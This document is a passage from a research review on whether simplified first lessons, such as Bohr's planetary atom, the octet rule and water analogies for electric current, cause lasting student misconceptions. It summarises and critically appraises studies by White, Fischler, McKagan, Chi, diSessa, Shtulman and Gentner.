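White, Frederiksen and Spoehr (1993), in *Reductionistic Conceptual Models and the Acquisition of Electrical Expertise*, tested whether explaining why charge moves helps learners. Nineteen Brown University undergraduates who knew little about electricity worked with the slice model for an average of four and a half hours. Near the beginning, nine also read that charged particles repel one another and so spread out from crowded places. The other ten read a description that did not mention particles. The two groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand. The table shows their average scores afterwards.

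| Task | With particles | Without particles |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining ideas such as voltage | 86% | 77% |
| Predicting whether a bulb lights | 84% | 83% |
| The two predictions that require reasoning about voltage | 39% | 20% |
| Comparing voltages or currents | 81% | 66% |
| Calculating voltages and currents | 43% | 28% |
| Designing circuits with two switches | 58% | 65% |

White and colleagues attribute the pattern to a common misconception that the battery supplies a current, which then follows the path of least resistance. This idea gives the right answer to most questions about whether a bulb lights, and the groups did equally well on those. It fails on questions about how voltage is shared around a circuit, and the students who had read about particles did better on those. The researchers suggest that these students already had an explanation for why charge moves, so they did not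 need to invent another.

The groups were small, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and the gap on calculations was not statistically significant. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which researchers changed what students learned first and later checked for a particular misconception. It supports choosing the first model carefully more than it supports keeping that model simple, because both groups began with a simplification and the group given the more detailed one did better.

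Seeing how the models connect also seems to help. Frederiksen, White and Gutwill (1999), in *Dynamic Mental Models in Learning Science*, found that high school students solved more problems about current and voltage when they learned how three models of electricity follow from one another. Clement and Steinberg (2002), in *Step-Wise Evolution of Mental Models of Electric Circuits*, followed one student through a similar process of building, testing and revising models. They stress the role of moments when a circuit did something the student had not expected.

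### Which simple models can grow

White and Frederiksen (1990), in *Causal Model Progressions as a Foundation for Intelligent Learning Environments*, discuss two constraints on such a sequence. Each model has to be easy enough to learn, and its account of cause and effect has to be consistent with the models that follow. The second constraint gives teachers a fairly practical way to tell a model that students can extend from one they will have to discard. A teacher can list the steps a student would use to reason with the simple model and check whether each is still true in the fuller account. The idea that a difference in charge makes charge flow passes this test, because a physicist would add a great deal to it but would not tell the student to stop believing it.

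Many simple models are partly correct. For example, Schrödinger's account of the atom keeps the fixed energy levels of Bohr's model but not its circular orbits. A beginner can't tell which part is correct, and the orbits are much easier to picture than the energy levels.

Even if a model passes the test, a student can apply it beyond the range in which it is correct, as the medical students did when they used the way a frog's leg muscle stretches to explain a failing heart. A simple model therefore needs a stated limit as well as a sound account of causes.

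### The planetary atom as a test case

Bohr's model is the closest thing to a direct test of the dispute, because some courses have taught it and others have deliberately left it out. Helmut Fischler of the Free University of Berlin and his colleague Michael Lichtfeldt developed one of the best-known approaches that omit it. Fischler explains the reasoning in a paper in Zollman, Rebello and colleagues (1999), *Research on Teaching and Learning Quantum Mechanics*. He agrees that teachers must simplify, but says that a simplified model should be "capable of being extended". He thinks that Bohr's is not, and that each success students have with the idea of an orbit makes the idea harder to give up.

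His course for Berlin high schools therefore avoided orbits and comparisons with everyday objects. It opened with experiments in which electrons form patterns like those of waves, and soon introduced Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. According to this principle, the more narrowly a particle is confined, the more its momentum must vary. Squeezing an electron into a smaller space therefore raises its energy of motion, which Fischler calls localization energy. An atom doesn't collapse because, as an electron moves closer to the nucleus, its electrical energy falls but its localization energy rises. The atom is stable where the total is lowest.

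Eleven classes took the new course, and 14 others followed the usual Berlin syllabus. Five weeks after the teaching ended, the researchers asked students why atoms are stable. In the new course, 68% answered in terms of localization energy, compared with 7% in the usual one. The researchers also rated how far each student's ideas had changed overall, and judged the change satisfactory or complete for 67% of students in the new course and 2% in the usual one.

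The differences are very large, but it is hard to say what caused them. McKagan and colleagues point out that the Berlin team did not describe the usual course, so the results could come from any of the ways the two courses differed. The team also did not explain how it rated students' ideas. The question about stability favoured the new course, which had taught localization energy as the answer.

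Another difficulty is that the students had met the planetary atom long before the new course, which left it out of its lessons. Of the 240 students whose earlier answers Fischler analysed, 63% explained the atom as an electron circling the nucleus. Fischler attributes the improvement partly to students becoming aware of their own ideas and starting to question them. If so, the course may have worked because it challenged the planetary atom rather than because it never mentioned Bohr.

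Leaving out a simple model may achieve little if the course does not also challenge what students already believe. Zollman and colleagues report that Sanjay Rebello and Dean Zollman taught 17 students at Kansas State University, in the United States, about atoms and carefully avoided Bohr's model. They used energy diagrams instead, in which a higher line stands for a higher energy. Most of the students kept the planetary model they had learned earlier. Most also mistook the height of each line for the electron's distance from the nucleus, so the new diagram had produced its own error, which looks like the old model in a new form.

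McKagan's group at the University of Colorado took the opposite approach and taught Bohr's model as one of a series. Their course for engineers covered six models of the atom, from the solid ball of the ancient Greek philosopher Democritus to Schrödinger's cloud of probability. Students learned what each model explained and where it failed. In the final exam's question on the hydrogen atom, they had to explain, among other things, how to think about the electron's distance from the nucleus, without being told which model to use.

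In the first two semesters, 23% and 29% of students described the atom using Bohr's model alone. The researchers were disappointed, and thought the long gap between the early models and Schrödinger's was to blame. The course had covered the early models and then spent about five weeks on the mathematics and physics of waves. When it reached Schrödinger's model, many students did not connect it with the earlier ones at all. For the next two semesters, the course went back over the earlier models and showed why Schrödinger's was an improvement. The share using Bohr's model alone fell to between 13% and 16%, and between 76% and 80% used Schrödinger's, some of them alongside another model.

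A different lecturer taught those later semesters, and the exams had fewer long questions, so students had more time for this one. But the students did no better than earlier classes on 23 multiple-choice questions that appeared in all four exams, which makes it less likely that they were stronger or better taught in general. McKagan and colleagues also found two earlier courses that contrasted Bohr's model with quantum ones. Afterwards, 77% of students in a German secondary school drew a quantum atom, as did 99% of a group of teachers and trainee teachers in Greece.

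The Colorado researchers conclude that teaching Bohr's model is not an obstacle to learning Schrödinger's. Their results show that it doesn't stop most students in a well-designed course, but they can't show that it does no harm, because the study had no group that skipped Bohr's model. Perhaps fewer than 13% would have ended up with an orbit model if the course had started with something else, or perhaps more would have, as in Kansas. The exam was also fairly undemanding. Many students could list the features of each model but had trouble explaining why one had replaced another.

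The harm in keeping the orbit model depends on what else a student uses it for. *University chemistry students' interpretations of multiple representations of the helium atom* (2019) describes earlier research in which students with a Bohr-like picture thought that electrons move while atoms stay still, and that heating a substance makes its molecules fall apart. A student who believed this would misunderstand how ice melts, which has nothing to do with orbits.

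Some newer courses avoid the choice between an orbit and a cloud by starting with quantum systems simpler than an atom, which have only two possible states. They build the lessons around a few key experiments. *Secondary school learners reasoning about quantum randomness* cites a 2024 study by Bitzenbauer and colleagues in which three such courses taught quantum measurement more effectively than the traditional method. A two-state system is drastically simplified, but it obeys the same quantum rules as more complicated systems, so students can extend it. The result doesn't show whether these students would later describe atoms better, but it suggests that a first model can be simple without being an everyday picture.

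### Whether the first model causes the later error

Judging by these studies, a simplified first model is probably not enough by itself to cause a lasting error. The Colorado team taught Bohr's model in all four semesters, but roughly halved the share of students who relied on it alone by changing what came afterwards. Errors can also arise without a simplified lesson, as when White and Frederiksen's students invented wrong explanations where the program offered none.

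First models seem to influence which errors people make. The best evidence is the Brown University experiment, because its two groups differed mainly in a short explanation near the start and later performed differently on the questions where a known misconception gives wrong answers. Spiro's group worried both about what first models leave out and about what they get wrong. In the experiment, the students went wrong because their first model lacked something, which gives some support to the concern about omissions, but the experiment did not test the harm from models that contain something false.

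Early ideas can last. In a paper that Zollman and colleagues also include, Peter Fletcher and Ian Johnston compared how first-year and third-year physics students explained what a wave is. They found very little development, and most of the third-year students still had the view of waves they had learned at school. This fits the claim that early models block later ones, but the result would be the same if the university courses had never given students a reason to revise an idea that worked well enough.

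The mistake may also come from how students understand models in general. *Exploring the relationship between students' conceptual understanding and model thinking* (2023) connects wrong ideas in quantum physics with a habit of taking models too literally. A student who thinks every diagram is a picture of the real thing will be misled by Bohr's atom, and probably also by whatever replaces it, as the students in Kansas were by the energy diagram. If so, teaching students what a model is might prevent more errors than choosing a better model. The paper also notes that researchers had not yet directly studied how an understanding of models affects the learning of quantum physics.

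Comparing students who start with a simplified account to students who start with a fuller one could distinguish between these explanations, but only if the students have no picture of the subject yet. The atom is a poor topic for this because children learn the planetary model from school and television well before researchers could test them. A less familiar topic would work better, preferably one whose parts behave differently in combination, because Spiro's group expects simple introductions to do the most harm there.

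The final test would also have to come much later than it usually does. Fischler's students answered their second questionnaire five weeks after the course, and the Colorado students were last tested in their course's final exam. In their 1992 report to the US Army, Spiro and colleagues complained that most studies of learning strategies do not look at the later consequences of early learning, and suggested that this was why the harm had gone largely unnoticed. Most of these studies would have counted a simplification as a success if it helped students to the end of a course but misled them two years later.

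## What a misconception is: a theory, a wrong category, loose fragments or a habit held in check

Researchers disagree about what in a student's mind leads her to give the same wrong answer before and after a course. She may have a wrong theory of the subject, or she may have put the subject in the wrong category. She may put her answer together on the spot from rules of thumb, or she may be failing to hold back an idea she has already rejected. Which explanation is correct affects what a simplified first lesson does to her and how a teacher could correct the resulting error.

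### A theory of one's own

The psychologist Susan Carey, in *Cognitive Science and Science Education* (1986), starts from a paradox. People understand new information by relating it to what they already know, but a science course teaches ideas that students have nothing to relate to. Carey answers that students fit the lesson into their own ideas about how the world works, so they understand it, but not in the way the teacher meant.

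Her main example is a tossed coin. Researchers ask students to draw the forces on the coin while it is rising. Ignoring air resistance, a physicist draws only gravity. Many students, including some with a year of university physics, add an upward force that they say came from the hand. They think the coin rises while this force is stronger than gravity and falls once it is weaker. The psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that such students hold much the same theory as medieval scholars, who thought that a moving object carries a supply of "impetus" that gradually runs out. The theory also explains why about a quarter of people, when asked to draw the path of a ball that shoots off a cliff, drew it falling straight down for part of the way, as though its sideways force had run out.

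Carey distinguishes two ways a student's ideas can differ from an expert's. A student who thinks that heavy objects fall faster than light ones may simply have a false belief, while meaning the same by "heavy" and "faster" as a physicist does. A deeper difference arises when the student and the expert have different concepts. Laurence Viennot, a French researcher, found that students used "force" both for a push on an object and for a supply inside the object that keeps it moving. Physicists have no concept that combines the two. If a teacher tells such a student that no upward force acts on a tossed coin, she understands "force" in her own sense, so the claim seems obviously false to her.

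Stella Vosniadou, who studied how children picture the Earth, calls the most basic of these theories framework theories. They consist of assumptions that a child has never had reason to question, such as that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. A child who hears that the Earth is round has to reconcile this with the flat ground outside. Some children picture a disc, which is both round and flat. Others picture a hollow ball with people living on a flat floor inside. Children invent these hybrid models themselves, and each model is consistent with what the teacher said.

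On this account, a simplified first lesson is risky when it gives learners a new fact without addressing the assumption that conflicts with it. Children who are told, correctly, that the Earth is round can still picture it as a flat disc. The remedy is to find the assumption and address it, for example by explaining why a very large ball looks flat to someone standing on it and why people on the other side don't fall off. Adding more facts may not help. In a study Carey cites, ten- and eleven-year-olds who had just spent two weeks learning about the brain and nerves were as likely as other children to think that the brain has nothing to do with breathing or sneezing.

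Critics usually object that students are too inconsistent to have theories, since many explain one problem one way and the next another way. Carey replies that a theory only has to be consistent about what it is mainly meant to explain, and that anyone could make a historical scientist look confused by asking about cases at the edge of his theory. This is a fair reply, but unless researchers say in advance which cases are central, almost no evidence could count against the account. The evidence for the hybrid Earths is also weaker than it first seemed. When Gavin Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki and colleagues let children choose between pictures instead of drawing their own, the researchers found few coherent models and many mixtures of right and wrong ideas.

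### The wrong kind of thing

Michelene Chi, a psychologist then at the University of Pittsburgh, wanted to explain why some misconceptions disappear with ordinary teaching and others don't. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation. Chi's *Barriers to Conceptual Change in Learning Science Concepts* compares the electron with electric current. Both are abstract and invisible, but students find the electron much easier.

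According to Chi, students put current in the wrong category. People sort everything they learn about into basic kinds, such as objects, substances and processes, and assume that a new thing has the properties of its kind. The kinds are so different that mixing them up produces nonsense, such as "a dog is an hour long", rather than a simple falsehood like "a dog is purple". A student who takes current for a substance will expect it to leave the battery, travel along the wire and get used up in the first bulb. In physics, current is a process, the overall drift of charge all round the circuit at once, and nothing gets used up except energy. But each new sentence in the textbook seems to fit the student's picture, so she has no reason to change it.

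Chi argues in *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008) that errors within the right category are much easier to correct. In one study, 12 thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds held 31 firm but false beliefs about the circulation, such as that all blood vessels have valves. They corrected 71% of these beliefs after reading a text that contradicted them. Whole models can change too. Of eight students who thought that blood travels round the body in one loop, five had the correct two-loop model after reading a passage and explaining it to themselves. Similarly, most of the Finnish medical students gave up the single loop by their second year. But knowing more facts didn't protect students from the single-loop model. Among 22 who held it, the number of correct beliefs about the circulation ranged from 5 to 35.

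Chi contrasts these successes with a student who had to write her ideas about motion as rules for a computer program. The program kept giving answers she didn't expect about a falling apple, so she repeatedly rewrote her rule about gravity. She was willing to change her mind, but in each new version she still assumed that every motion needs something to supply it with force. Chi thinks that correcting single beliefs could not have helped her, because she was mistaken about what kind of thing a force is.

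Students also easily mistake some processes for others. Aeroplanes fly in a V because the lead pilot tells the others where to go. Geese form a V without any bird directing the others, because each one looks for the spot where flying takes the least effort. Chi calls the first kind of process direct and the second emergent. Heat spreads by an emergent process, through countless collisions in which fast molecules speed up slow ones, but students tend to imagine hot molecules travelling from the hot place to the cold one. Emergent processes have several of the features that Feltovich and colleagues thought make medical concepts hard.

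On Chi's account, a very simple first lesson does no lasting harm if it puts the concept in the right category, but a detailed one that gets the category wrong will mislead students however carefully the teacher lists its limits. Chi and James Slotta, her doctoral student, therefore advised teachers to teach the category first, and not to compare electric current with flowing water or try to lead students gradually from their old idea to the new one. A child can accept that a whale is a mammal because she already knows about mammals, but most students have never heard of emergent processes, so telling them that current is one means nothing.

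### Teaching the category before the subject

Slotta and Chi (1996), in *Understanding Constraint-Based Processes*, tested this advice on 22 undergraduates with no training in electricity, and published a fuller account in 2006. Each student attended two sessions of about two hours. In the first, half used a computer lesson on "equilibration processes", with simulations of air pushing up a piston and of one liquid spreading through another. The lesson, which never mentioned electricity, taught that such processes have no clear chain of cause and effect, involve many parts interacting at once, and continue after they reach a balance. The other half read a textbook passage about gases and fluids.

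In the second session, all the students read the same textbook chapters on electricity, from which the researchers had removed the water analogy. Before and after, they answered eight questions about simple circuits, such as whether a bulb would dim when someone switched on a second one, and explained their answers.

The trained group's scores improved by 29% and the other group's by 8%. The difference, slightly more than one standard deviation, is large, but with 11 students in each group the true effect could be much smaller. The trained students also began to talk about current as a process, while the others kept describing it as a substance. Nearly all of this change came from the students who had understood the training best.

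The change in language is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted phrases about balance, simultaneous events and independent parts as signs of process thinking, and the training had just taught students to use such phrases. The better answers are stronger evidence, but the comparison group had spent their first session reading about fluids, which may have encouraged them to think of current as a fluid.

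Later work gave mixed results. Slotta (2010) wrote that a similar programme for engineering students seemed to be working. But *Repairing Student Misconceptions Using Ontology Training*, a study of engineering students in their last two years, reports a disappointing result for heat transfer. It suggests that the test questions may have been poor, or that the students' earlier courses on heat had become an obstacle. Slotta also wrote that years of working with schools had made him doubt that learning is as mechanical as correcting the category and then teaching the subject.

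### Whether experts keep to one category

Chi's account relies on a sharp contrast between novices and experts. Slotta, Chi and Joram found one in 1995, when the fourteen- and fifteen-year-olds in their study explained heat, light and current as substances and the physics graduates did not.

Gupta, Hammer and Redish (2008), in *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics*, object that this contrast depends on the situation. They found that in their talk and writing at work, physicists switch between substance and process language as it suits them, and that students do the same in everyday conversation and in class. Gupta and colleagues conclude that becoming an expert means learning to switch between the categories well, and that a teacher who bans substance language takes away something students need.

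An example they quote from Slotta and Chi's own data supports them. A student explaining a circuit with several branches said that the electricity in each branch, added up, would equal the total the battery put out. Slotta and Chi counted "added up" as a sign that the student took current for a substance. But the branch currents do add up to the total, a rule physicists use all the time. Thinking of current as a quantity of stuff helped the student get it right.

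The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. *Perspectives in Quantum Physics* (2011) quotes Slotta and Chi as accepting that physicists often use substance-like models in everyday reasoning, while knowing when to abandon them. If so, experts differ from novices in knowing where the model fails, just as the working scientists who still use Bohr's atom for simple problems know its limits. A simplified lesson would then do less harm if students also learned its limits, but Chi's advice to avoid the wrong category altogether rules out such a lesson.

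### Loose fragments

Andrea diSessa, a physicist and education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that most students have a settled idea of force or current. He thinks people have hundreds of small intuitive rules, which they learn from experience and rarely put into words. He calls these rules phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One is that more effort brings more result, and another is that being closer to something makes its effect stronger.

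The rules are neither true nor false in themselves, and most work well most of the time. An error occurs when a question brings the wrong one to mind. For example, many people say that summer is warm because the Earth is nearer the sun, but they may never have believed this before someone asked. The question made them think of fires and lamps, and they used the rule about closeness to answer it. The same rule would explain why physics students could argue that the nearer ship would be hit first even though they didn't think it likely.

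Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994) used this view in *Misconceptions Reconceived* to argue against the common advice that teachers should confront and replace misconceptions. They accept that students make the reported errors, but object that students can only build new knowledge out of what they already know. If a student's ideas about motion are simply wrong and have to go, it is unclear what she could use to understand the correct ones. Confrontation also assumes that she will recognise the expert's idea as better, but she may not yet have learned the standards for judging it. It also gives her the message that her attempts to make sense of things are worthless.

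They also argue that errors usually come from knowledge that works somewhere else. Some children think 3.671 is bigger than 3.4 because 671 is bigger than 4. Their answer is right, but they got it by treating decimals as whole numbers, which only works reliably when both numbers have the same number of decimal places. Other children think 3.4 is bigger because tenths are bigger than thousandths. This is true, but they don't consider how many thousandths there are. Both groups can keep what they know about whole numbers and fractions, but they need to learn when it applies.

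Ordinary reasoning can be quite sophisticated when the subject is familiar. DiSessa asked education students with no physics background what keeps a bicycle's frame from falling to the ground. Most first guessed that the spokes below the hub hold it up, as a pile of books holds up the top one. This idea was wrong, but it wasn't entrenched. When someone pointed out that spokes are under tension, so the lower ones pull the hub down, the students often dropped the idea at once and looked for another.

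In diSessa's (2002) view, an expert's concept consists of many such elements, which the student has gradually adjusted, added to and reorganised. Some of them may have had nothing to do with the beginner's version of the concept. A simplified first lesson is therefore unlikely to block later learning by itself. It gives the student some useful elements and makes her more likely to use them in certain situations, including some where they don't apply. To correct this, a teacher would give her varied cases and help her notice which idea suits which case. Spiro's group recommends much the same in cognitive flexibility theory, although they started from a more pessimistic view of simple lessons.

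The fragments view explains why students change their answers when a question is reworded. It explains less easily why so many students make the same error and keep it for years, though common experiences and similar exam questions might be enough. According to *What students' learning of representations tells us about constructivism*, the theory view and the fragments view lead to different predictions about students' behavior, so experiments can help decide between them. The errors medical students made about heart failure fit both views. The errors supported one another, as the parts of a theory would, but many of the students knew about activation and didn't think of it when explaining why hearts fail, which suggests separate pieces of knowledge.

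### Old ideas held in check

In all three accounts, a student can eventually understand the correct idea. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel, psychologists at Occidental College, asked what then happens to her old idea. If she still has it and has to suppress it, she should take longer to answer questions on which it disagrees with science than to answer other questions. If it is gone, those questions should be no harder for her than the others.

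Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, asked 65 undergraduates to judge as quickly as they could whether 200 statements were true. Intuition and science give the same answer for half the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflicting answers for the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The statements in the two halves were similar in length and covered the same kinds of relation. The last column of the table shows how much longer students took when intuition and science conflicted.

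| Subject | Correct when they agree | Correct when they conflict | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Germs | 90% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 |
| Living things and the body | 94% | 71% | 0.52 |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 |
| Forces and motion | 78% | 50% | 0.15 |
| Heat | 85% | 61% | 0.56 |
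| Waves | 81% | 59% | 0.37 |

Students were less accurate and slower in all ten subjects when intuition and science conflicted. The delay averaged about a third of a second, although the delays for inheritance and for forces and motion could easily have been due to chance. Scientific American describes a larger version with 150 students, which the researchers published in 2012.

Many of the students may never have learned the science, so their lower accuracy is not evidence of suppression. On evolution and forces they did no better than chance. The delay is more interesting, and it remained in nine of the ten topics when the researchers counted only correct answers. But some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, and people also take longer when they are unsure. The conflicting statements may also have been harder or odder. "Cold pennies are denser than hot pennies" takes some thought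 even for someone with no misconception to suppress.

The researchers also expected a longer delay in subjects where people usually learn the science later in life, and they report delays of 0.51 seconds for those subjects and 0.38 for the early ones. Their figures for the separate subjects don't support this. The five late subjects in the lower half of the table average 0.30 seconds, which is shorter than the 0.38 average for the five early ones.

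Experts are a better test because they clearly know the science. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite a study in which biology professors at Yale classified plants as living things more slowly and less accurately than they did animals. Young children often deny that plants are alive, and the professors had presumably given up that idea decades earlier. In a later study, Shtulman and a colleague compared 104 people, whose average age was about 20, to 48 people who averaged 65. The older people were just as accurate but showed a longer delay, and professional scientists showed a delay too.

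Deborah Kelemen and her colleagues at Boston University found in 2013 that physicists and other scientists more often accepted statements that give nature a purpose when they were under time pressure. One example is that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Kelemen takes this as a childhood way of thinking that training suppresses but doesn't remove. A hurried reader might also accept the sentence because trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it, and only the words "so that" are wrong.

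Brain imaging has not settled the matter. In a study published in 2014, Steve Masson and colleagues scanned physics students and humanities students, roughly a dozen of each, while they judged whether pictures of circuits were correct. Some pictures showed a bulb shining with only one wire connected to the battery, as many beginners expect. While viewing these, the physics students had more activity than the humanities students in areas at the front of the brain that help people hold back a response. The researchers concluded that the physics students were suppressing the old idea. However, these areas are also active when people notice a mistake or concentrate on something difficult, and the physics students were the ones who knew that the circuits were wrong. The researchers also did not check whether the physics students had ever shared the beginners' idea.

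Together, the results make it likely that at least some early ideas survive in people who have since learned the correct ones. The effects are small, though, since a biologist who takes a moment longer to classify a fern still classifies it correctly.

If later teaching only suppresses the old idea, a simplified first lesson leaves a permanent trace even when that teaching succeeds. The old idea would return mainly when people are tired, distracted or in a hurry. Teachers could not remove it, but they could help students use the correct idea more often. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, tried this with undergraduates, using pictures that suggested the scientific view and, in a second study, a lesson that explained the science and corrected common errors. Both made students more accurate at judging counterintuitive statements, but no faster.

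Suppression is compatible with the other accounts, since people could be suppressing a theory, a wrong category or a single rule of thumb. It fits best with the fragments account. If experts build their concepts from the same pieces as beginners and still use those pieces elsewhere, there is no reason to expect the pieces to disappear.

### Ideas that come from the classroom

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ideas that people form in everyday life. Children see the sun cross the sky every day, and they find that objects stop moving when they stop pushing them. A wrong idea that comes from a lesson has had much less time to take hold, and daily life rarely confirms it, so it might be easier to give up. But students learn it from someone they trust, practise it in exercises and get marks for it.

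Arithmetic offers some evidence, because Smith and colleagues note that misconceptions in mathematics usually come from earlier teaching. Schools often introduce multiplication as repeated addition, so that 3 × 4 means 4 + 4 + 4. Children reasonably conclude that multiplying makes numbers bigger, which is false for 0.5 × 4. Efraim Fischbein and colleagues concluded in 1985 that these first models keep influencing people without their knowledge, even after they have learned the correct mathematics. Shtulman and Valcarcel later proposed something similar for science. In their experiment, the longest delay was for fractions, where students had to ignore what they knew about whole numbers to see that 1/13 is greater than 1/30. However, children begin to count before they start school, and comparing two fractions may take longer simply because it requires some calculation.

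The octet rule in chemistry is a clearer case, since nobody learns about electron shells from everyday experience. An atom's electrons are arranged in layers called shells. Neon and argon have eight electrons in the outer shell and hardly react with anything. In many common compounds, atoms of other elements also end up with eight. Sodium has one outer electron and chlorine has seven, so when they form salt, sodium loses one and chlorine gains one. The rule helps beginners predict which compounds exist.

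Keith Taber, a former chemistry teacher who became a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found that many students turn this rule into an explanation, saying that atoms react because they want or need a full shell. As a result, students think that a lone sodium atom would shed its outer electron by itself, although removing the electron takes a good deal of energy. Many also judge that a sodium atom with seven extra electrons would be stable because its outer shell would hold eight, but the electrons would repel one another far too strongly. Students also use full shells to explain why hydrogen reacts with fluorine, even though the atoms in both gases already have full shells before they react.

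These students learned the octet rule in their lessons, and some kept relying on it after they had learned a better explanation based on the electrical forces between charges. Taber followed one student through a college chemistry course. The student came to explain bonds by forces and by energy, but he also kept explaining them by full shells. A taught idea can therefore persist alongside the correct one, much as everyday ideas seem to. A study of one student can't show how common this is, and Taber had no comparison group that learned chemistry without the rule.

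The octet error also comes partly from everyday thinking. "Atoms react so that they can fill their shells" has the same form as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Students learned about shells in the lesson, but they were explaining things by their purpose long before that. The error about heart failure may have formed in a similar way, if students drew on what they already knew about elastic.

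Taught misconceptions may therefore last longest when they match a way of thinking that students already had. A simplification that matches nothing in everyday experience would then fade once students stopped practising it. Researchers could test this by teaching people an invented subject in which one simplification is intuitive and another isn't, correcting both, and measuring months later which still causes errors or delays.

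## Whether an analogy decides which errors people make: water, electric current and blood

A teacher who compares electric current to water may cause her students to make particular errors that a different analogy would have prevented. Alternatively, the analogy may be only a convenient way of talking, and the errors may come from elsewhere. Researchers can test this by checking whether people who use different analogies for the same subject get different questions wrong. Electric circuits suit this test well because current is invisible, people commonly use several analogies for it, and physicists agree on the right answers.

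### How an analogy carries ideas across

The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed structure mapping, an influential account of how analogies work. A learner first matches things in the source with things in the target. In the planetary picture of the atom, the sun matches the nucleus and a planet matches an electron. The learner then assumes that relations between things in the source also hold between their matches in the target, so "the planet revolves around the sun" becomes "the electron revolves around the nucleus". Learners mostly don't carry over attributes, which belong to one thing by itself, such as the sun's yellow color.

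The things an analogy matches don't need to look alike, as long as they play similar roles. Gray and Holyoak (2021) give the example of a lesson that compares a cell to a kitchen, and the ribosomes that produce proteins to cooks who prepare dishes.

Learners also don't carry over every relation. The sun is both hotter and more massive than its planets, but people who know that gravity is the point of the comparison tend to transfer only the difference in mass. Gentner's explanation is that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference she calls systematicity. The sun's greater mass helps explain why the planets go round it, while its heat explains nothing about their orbits. The system can even be an equation. The pull between two masses m and m′ at a distance R is

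F = G × m × m′ / R²

and the pull between two opposite charges has the same form, with charges in place of masses and a different constant. Someone who knows that gravity weakens with distance can therefore conclude, correctly, that the nucleus pulls less on an electron further out.

Everything a learner infers from an analogy is a guess that she has to check against what she knows about the target. A beginner knows very little about the target, so she may accept relations that don't hold there. For example, water runs out of a cut pipe, but current stops when someone cuts the wire. A child who reasons from pipes might expect electricity to leak from an empty socket.

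If structure mapping is right, a researcher who knows which analogy a person uses should be able to predict which problems that person will find easy and which they will get wrong.

### Two pictures of a circuit

Dedre and Donald Gentner tested the prediction in two experiments, reported in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983). They chose two analogies that people had used unprompted in interviews. Some people compared current to flowing water. Others pictured a crowd of small objects hurrying through passages, like cars on a motorway or, in one interview, "little devils" that someone has to trick into doing work.

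The table shows how each picture maps onto a circuit. The crowd in this version consists of mice on a race course.

| Electric circuit | Water | Moving crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | Pipe | Wide corridor |
| Battery | Pump or raised reservoir | Loudspeaker shouting encouragement |
| Resistor, such as a bulb | Narrow section of pipe | Gate in a barrier |
| Current, the charge passing a point each second | Water passing a point each second | Mice passing a point each second |
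| Voltage, the difference that drives the current | Difference in pressure | How hard the mice push |
| Resistance | Narrowness of the pipe | Narrowness of the gate |

Both analogies are most useful for showing that more pressure makes more water flow and a narrower pipe lets less through. In a circuit, this relation becomes Ohm's law (current equals voltage divided by resistance). Both analogies also separate current from voltage, which beginners tend to merge into a single "strength" of electricity. Nave, in *What's Wrong with the Water circuit analogy?*, adds that students can learn by examining where water and current differ.

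But the two pictures should help with different problems once a circuit has two batteries or two resistors. Two batteries in series (one after the other) drive more current than one, but two in parallel (side by side) drive the same current as one. Two resistors in series let less current through than one, but two in parallel let more through. Beginners often reason that more batteries mean more current and more resistors mean less, which is right for the series circuits but wrong for the parallel ones.

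The water analogy should make problems about batteries easier. The pressure at the bottom of a reservoir depends on the height of the water. Stacking one reservoir on another doubles the height, and so doubles the pressure and the flow. Putting them side by side doesn't change the height, so they only take longer to run dry. With the mouse analogy, it is much harder to predict the effect of adding a second loudspeaker.

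Picturing electric current as a crowd of mice and resistors as gates should make resistor problems easier. If the mice have to pass through two gates in a row, fewer get through each second than with one gate. If the gates are side by side, twice as many get through. People who picture water tend to see two narrow pipes as two obstacles, however they are arranged. One interviewee did this and predicted that two resistors in parallel would reduce the current. When the interviewer suggested thinking of a crowd instead, the interviewee soon worked out that twice as many people could get through two gates side by side.

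### Whether people with different pictures made different errors

In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physical science worked through a booklet of the four combinations. For each, they said whether the current and the voltage would be greater than, equal to or less than those in a circuit with one battery and one resistor. Afterwards, they described how they had been picturing electricity. Seven students had used water throughout and eight had used moving objects. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse.

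This result is encouraging for structure mapping but fragile. The researchers left out the other 21 students, mostly because they had switched between pictures or, in some cases, had thought of water but misunderstood reservoirs. Screening the water group for knowledge of reservoirs was reasonable, since an analogy can't help someone who doesn't know the source. But it also selected people likely to do well on batteries, and the other group faced no such test. The students had also chosen their own analogies, so some may have liked the water picture because they already understood batteries. Finally, the researchers called the crucial comparison significant at the 5% level, but its F value of 4.53 is just below the usual cut-off of 4.67 for this number of people.

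The second experiment avoided the problem of self-chosen analogies by teaching the analogies to students. Eighteen students with little or no knowledge of electronics read an explanation of Ohm's law and one of three analogies: the mice, water driven by a pump, or water driven by a reservoir. To stay in the study, they had to solve at least four of five simple calculations. They then compared currents and voltages in the four combined circuits and separately marked the amounts on scales.

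The researchers predicted that the mice would help most with parallel resistors, and that the reservoir would help most with combinations of batteries. The table gives the share of each kind of answer.

| Answer | Mice (7 people) | Pump (6) | Reservoir (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel resistors: current is the same or greater (comparison) | 93% | 58% | 70% |
| Parallel resistors: current is greater (scale) | 71% | 50% | 40% |
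| Parallel resistors: voltage is unchanged (comparison) | 86% | 42% | 50% |
| Parallel resistors: voltage is unchanged (scale) | 86% | 83% | 60% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage is unchanged (comparison) | 64% | 33% | 40% |
| Parallel batteries: voltage is unchanged (scale) | 86% | 33% | 20% |
| Series batteries: voltage is greater (comparison) | 57% | 50% | 60% |
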